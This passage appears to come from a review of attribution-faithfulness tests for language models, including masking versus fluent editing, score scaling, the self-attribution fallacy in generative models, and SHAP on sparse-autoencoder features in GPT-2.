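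Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested two versions of Gemma-2B, a small language model: one given extra training on each classification task, and a general instruction-following model. They counted a text as off-distribution if the classifier found it less probable than 99% of the original texts. For the general model, 93% to nearly 100% of texts with mask or "unknown" tokens were off-distribution, compared with 1% to 11% of texts from the editors. For the specially trained model, almost no altered texts were, whatever the replacement. They attribute this to robustness, but the extra training may also have made the model worse at recognising strange text.

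With one of the three editors, the average percentages of tokens masked were as follows, where SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews and AG-News contains news stories:

| Method | Specially trained: SST-2 | IMDB | AG-News | General: SST-2 | IMDB | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
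| Erasing one token at a time | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| Kernel SHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Random | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

The simplest methods did best on the film reviews, and no method clearly beat random choice on the news stories. Integrated gradients did about as well as random choice for the specially trained model, but the experiment approximated the integral with only five steps, far fewer than usual.

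The test may also reward maps that are merely plausible. If a map marks "wonderful", the editor can replace it with "awful", which would change almost any classifier's answer, even if the classifier being explained had relied on another word. Repeating the test with maps made for a different classifier would show how much of the score comes from plausibility alone.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a fault in tests that alter text by keeping each word with a probability equal to its attribution. Suppose one map gives four words the scores 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and another gives them exactly half as much. The maps agree on the words' relative importance, but the first keeps twice as many words on average, so it may look better at preserving the model's output.

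Huang and Chan raise all of a map's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $\pi$ is the fraction of words to keep. With $\pi = 0.5$, the first map needs no adjustment and the second needs $\alpha \approx 0.49$. The comparison is then fairer, but the test still blanks out the numbers that encode a word, so it doesn't solve the off-distribution problem that fluent replacements address.

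### Which output the map explains

A classifier gives one answer, but a language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". In a map for "noir", most of the credit may go to "Le chien est", because those words help predict what comes next. If only the English sentence can receive credit, the map points to "black".

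Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a language model's short answers to 120 factual questions. On average, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and formatting tokens the remaining 36%. Such a map correctly describes how the model chose the next token, but it doesn't show how the question led to the whole answer. Concluding from the map that the question hardly mattered is a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

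Holding the model's own tokens fixed, so that only the prompt could receive credit, also changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens. The rankings with and without this restriction had a correlation of 0.63 and shared only about half of their top five tokens. Explaining a token's probability instead of its raw score had a similar effect, with a correlation of 0.62. Nguyen recommends stating five things with any map: the score it explains, what stays fixed, the output in question, how the model generates that output, and which parts of the input can receive credit.

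These choices matter for a counterfactual pair of prompts because, if the model writes a new answer to the edited prompt, the two maps may explain different words. Scoring the original answer under both prompts keeps the maps comparable. Nguyen would also test a map of a whole answer this way.

The model in this experiment is also a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. The choice of subnetworks can change abruptly along the integrated-gradients path. With 200 steps, the scores typically missed their required total by 47%. When Nguyen fixed the choice of subnetworks, the error fell to 17%. This error could cause a size test that relies on completeness to fail for such a model. The rankings were still informative, beating random ones in removal tests for 91% of tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion.

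### Features inside a language model

Factors such as the sentiment of a review don't belong to any particular word, so some researchers attribute outputs to a model's internal features instead. These features can come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP on such features in GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

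They trained a probe (a simple classifier) to predict a film review's sentiment from the features, and used SHAP to explain the probe. Then they increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. SHAP's ranking of the features by importance correlated with the measured effects at 0.26 for a linear probe and 0.28 for a small neural network. For direction, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, and neither was statistically significant.

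The direction result for the linear probe has a simple explanation. The SHAP score for feature $j$, averaged over reviews, is

$$w_j\,(\bar x_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar x_j$ is the feature's average in the test reviews and $\mu_j$ is its average in the background sample. Both sets of reviews come from the same collection, so whether the difference is positive or negative is largely chance. The weight alone had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effect. SHAP scores for individual reviews also did better than averaged ones on direction, although their correlations among active features were still only 0.14 and 0.09.

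The comparison has another weakness because SHAP explains the probe, while the interventions measure GPT-2's own output. Even a perfect explanation of the probe could therefore differ from the measured effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch because people use such probes to learn about the language model. They also found that SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed much better with one another (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is weak evidence that any of them is right.

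Finally, they made pairs of sentences by adding an emotional clause to a neutral sentence or deleting the only emotional word from an emotional one. SHAP distinguished the changed features from randomly chosen ones with an AUROC of 0.79 after additions but only 0.52, close to chance, after deletions. They suggest this is because a deletion spreads small changes over many features. It may also be because they scored the edited sentence, where the features for a deleted word may no longer be active. Subtracting one sentence's map from the other's would avoid this asymmetry, because a deletion is an addition in reverse. For a linear probe, though, the difference between the maps is each feature's change multiplied by its weight, so finding the changed features would be trivial. A harder test would be whether the sizes and signs of those differences match each feature's effect on GPT-2.
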